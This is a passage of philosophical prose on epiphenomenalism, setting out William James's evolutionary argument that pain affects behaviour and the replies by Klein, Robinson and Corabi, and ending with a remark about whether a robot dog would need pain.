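Epiphenomenalists accept Fodor's doubt in its most extreme form, since they think feelings cause nothing. The biologist T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to a steam whistle, which runs on the engine's steam but doesn't help drive the engine.

Many people find epiphenomenalism absurd because it seems obvious that pain affects what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the epiphenomenalist's reply, that it is never obvious what causes what. For example, a mallet in a cartoon may appear to flatten a cat, but the drawing of the mallet has no effect on the drawing of the cat.

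The psychologist William James had a better objection to the view that feelings do nothing. Burns, wounds, hunger and suffocation are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. If feelings affect behaviour, evolution can explain this. In James's example, an animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and die within minutes. But if feelings do nothing, an animal could enjoy burns, pull away anyway, and leave just as many offspring. It would then be a coincidence that harmful things feel bad. If each of ten kinds of harm had an even and independent chance of feeling good or bad, the chance that all ten would feel bad would be 1 in 1,024.

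James allowed for exceptions, such as the pleasure of getting drunk, but thought that they concerned experiences that were not vital or not universal.

One reply is that feelings are a by-product of something useful. Blood is red because of the molecule that carries oxygen, and evolution could favour the molecule without favouring the colour. Perhaps it likewise favoured certain brain states, and pain came with them. Klein (2019) argues in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism* that James had already considered explanations of this kind. James regarded the fear of heights as a by-product because it varies enormously between people and does more harm than good. Pains connected with survival are different, since almost everyone finds a broken leg worse than a pulled hair.

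Klein adds that pains are complex and precise, which biologists usually treat as signs of natural selection. There are many kinds of pain, and worse injuries tend to hurt more. A sprained ankle hurts in a distinctive way when someone tries to walk on it. He compares pain with the pollination mechanism of the Australian triggerplant, which nobody thinks came about by accident. The plant's flower swings a column onto a visiting insect and dusts it with pollen.

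This is a good reply to the idea that pain is a side effect, but it may not be enough. Natural selection may have shaped only the circuits, each of which came with its own feeling that had no effect. The same account could explain the variety of feelings that Lacalli points to. But it doesn't explain why the brain states that register harm should come with unpleasant feelings, when they might have come with equally complex and precise pleasures.

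The philosopher William Robinson is an epiphenomenalist, but in Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, he calls the argument "formidable". He thinks that epiphenomenalists must either explain the match between harm and unpleasantness in another way or show that their opponents can't explain it either. He develops the second response, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Corabi. There are four possible combinations of how a burn feels and what that feeling makes an animal do:

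| The burn feels | The feeling makes the animal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| bad | pull away | it survives |
| good | stay | it dies |
| bad | stay | it dies |
| good | pull away | it survives |

Natural selection removes the animals in the middle two rows, but favors neither the first row nor the last over the other. James can explain why we are in the first row only if unpleasant feelings cause avoidance, and evolution doesn't explain why they do. Robinson argues that identifying an unpleasant feeling with a certain brain state doesn't help. As far as we can tell in advance, the brain state that makes us avoid burns might have turned out to be a pleasant feeling.

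One answer is that the last row makes no sense, because a feeling that always made animals flee from its cause could hardly be delight. This seems plausible, but it makes the tendency to cause avoidance part of what an unpleasant feeling is. An epiphenomenalist would reject that from the start, and anyone who accepts it can dismiss epiphenomenalism without appealing to evolution.

Epiphenomenalists could explain the match by proposing a single law that any brain state driving avoidance feels bad. Evolution would then make animals avoid burns, and the law would make burns unpleasant, without ten separate coincidences. Such a law looks contrived, but their opponents also need an unexplained link between unpleasantness and avoidance. James's argument still gives some support to the view that feelings affect behaviour, though less than the figure of 1 in 1,024 suggests. That view fits what people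 ordinarily believe about pain, and it doesn't need a separate law to match feelings that have no effects with useful behaviour.

Even if James is right that pain helps animals avoid harm, something else might be able to play the same part. His argument gives us a reason to think that pain helps a real dog protect its paw, but not that the robot dog would need pain to do the same.
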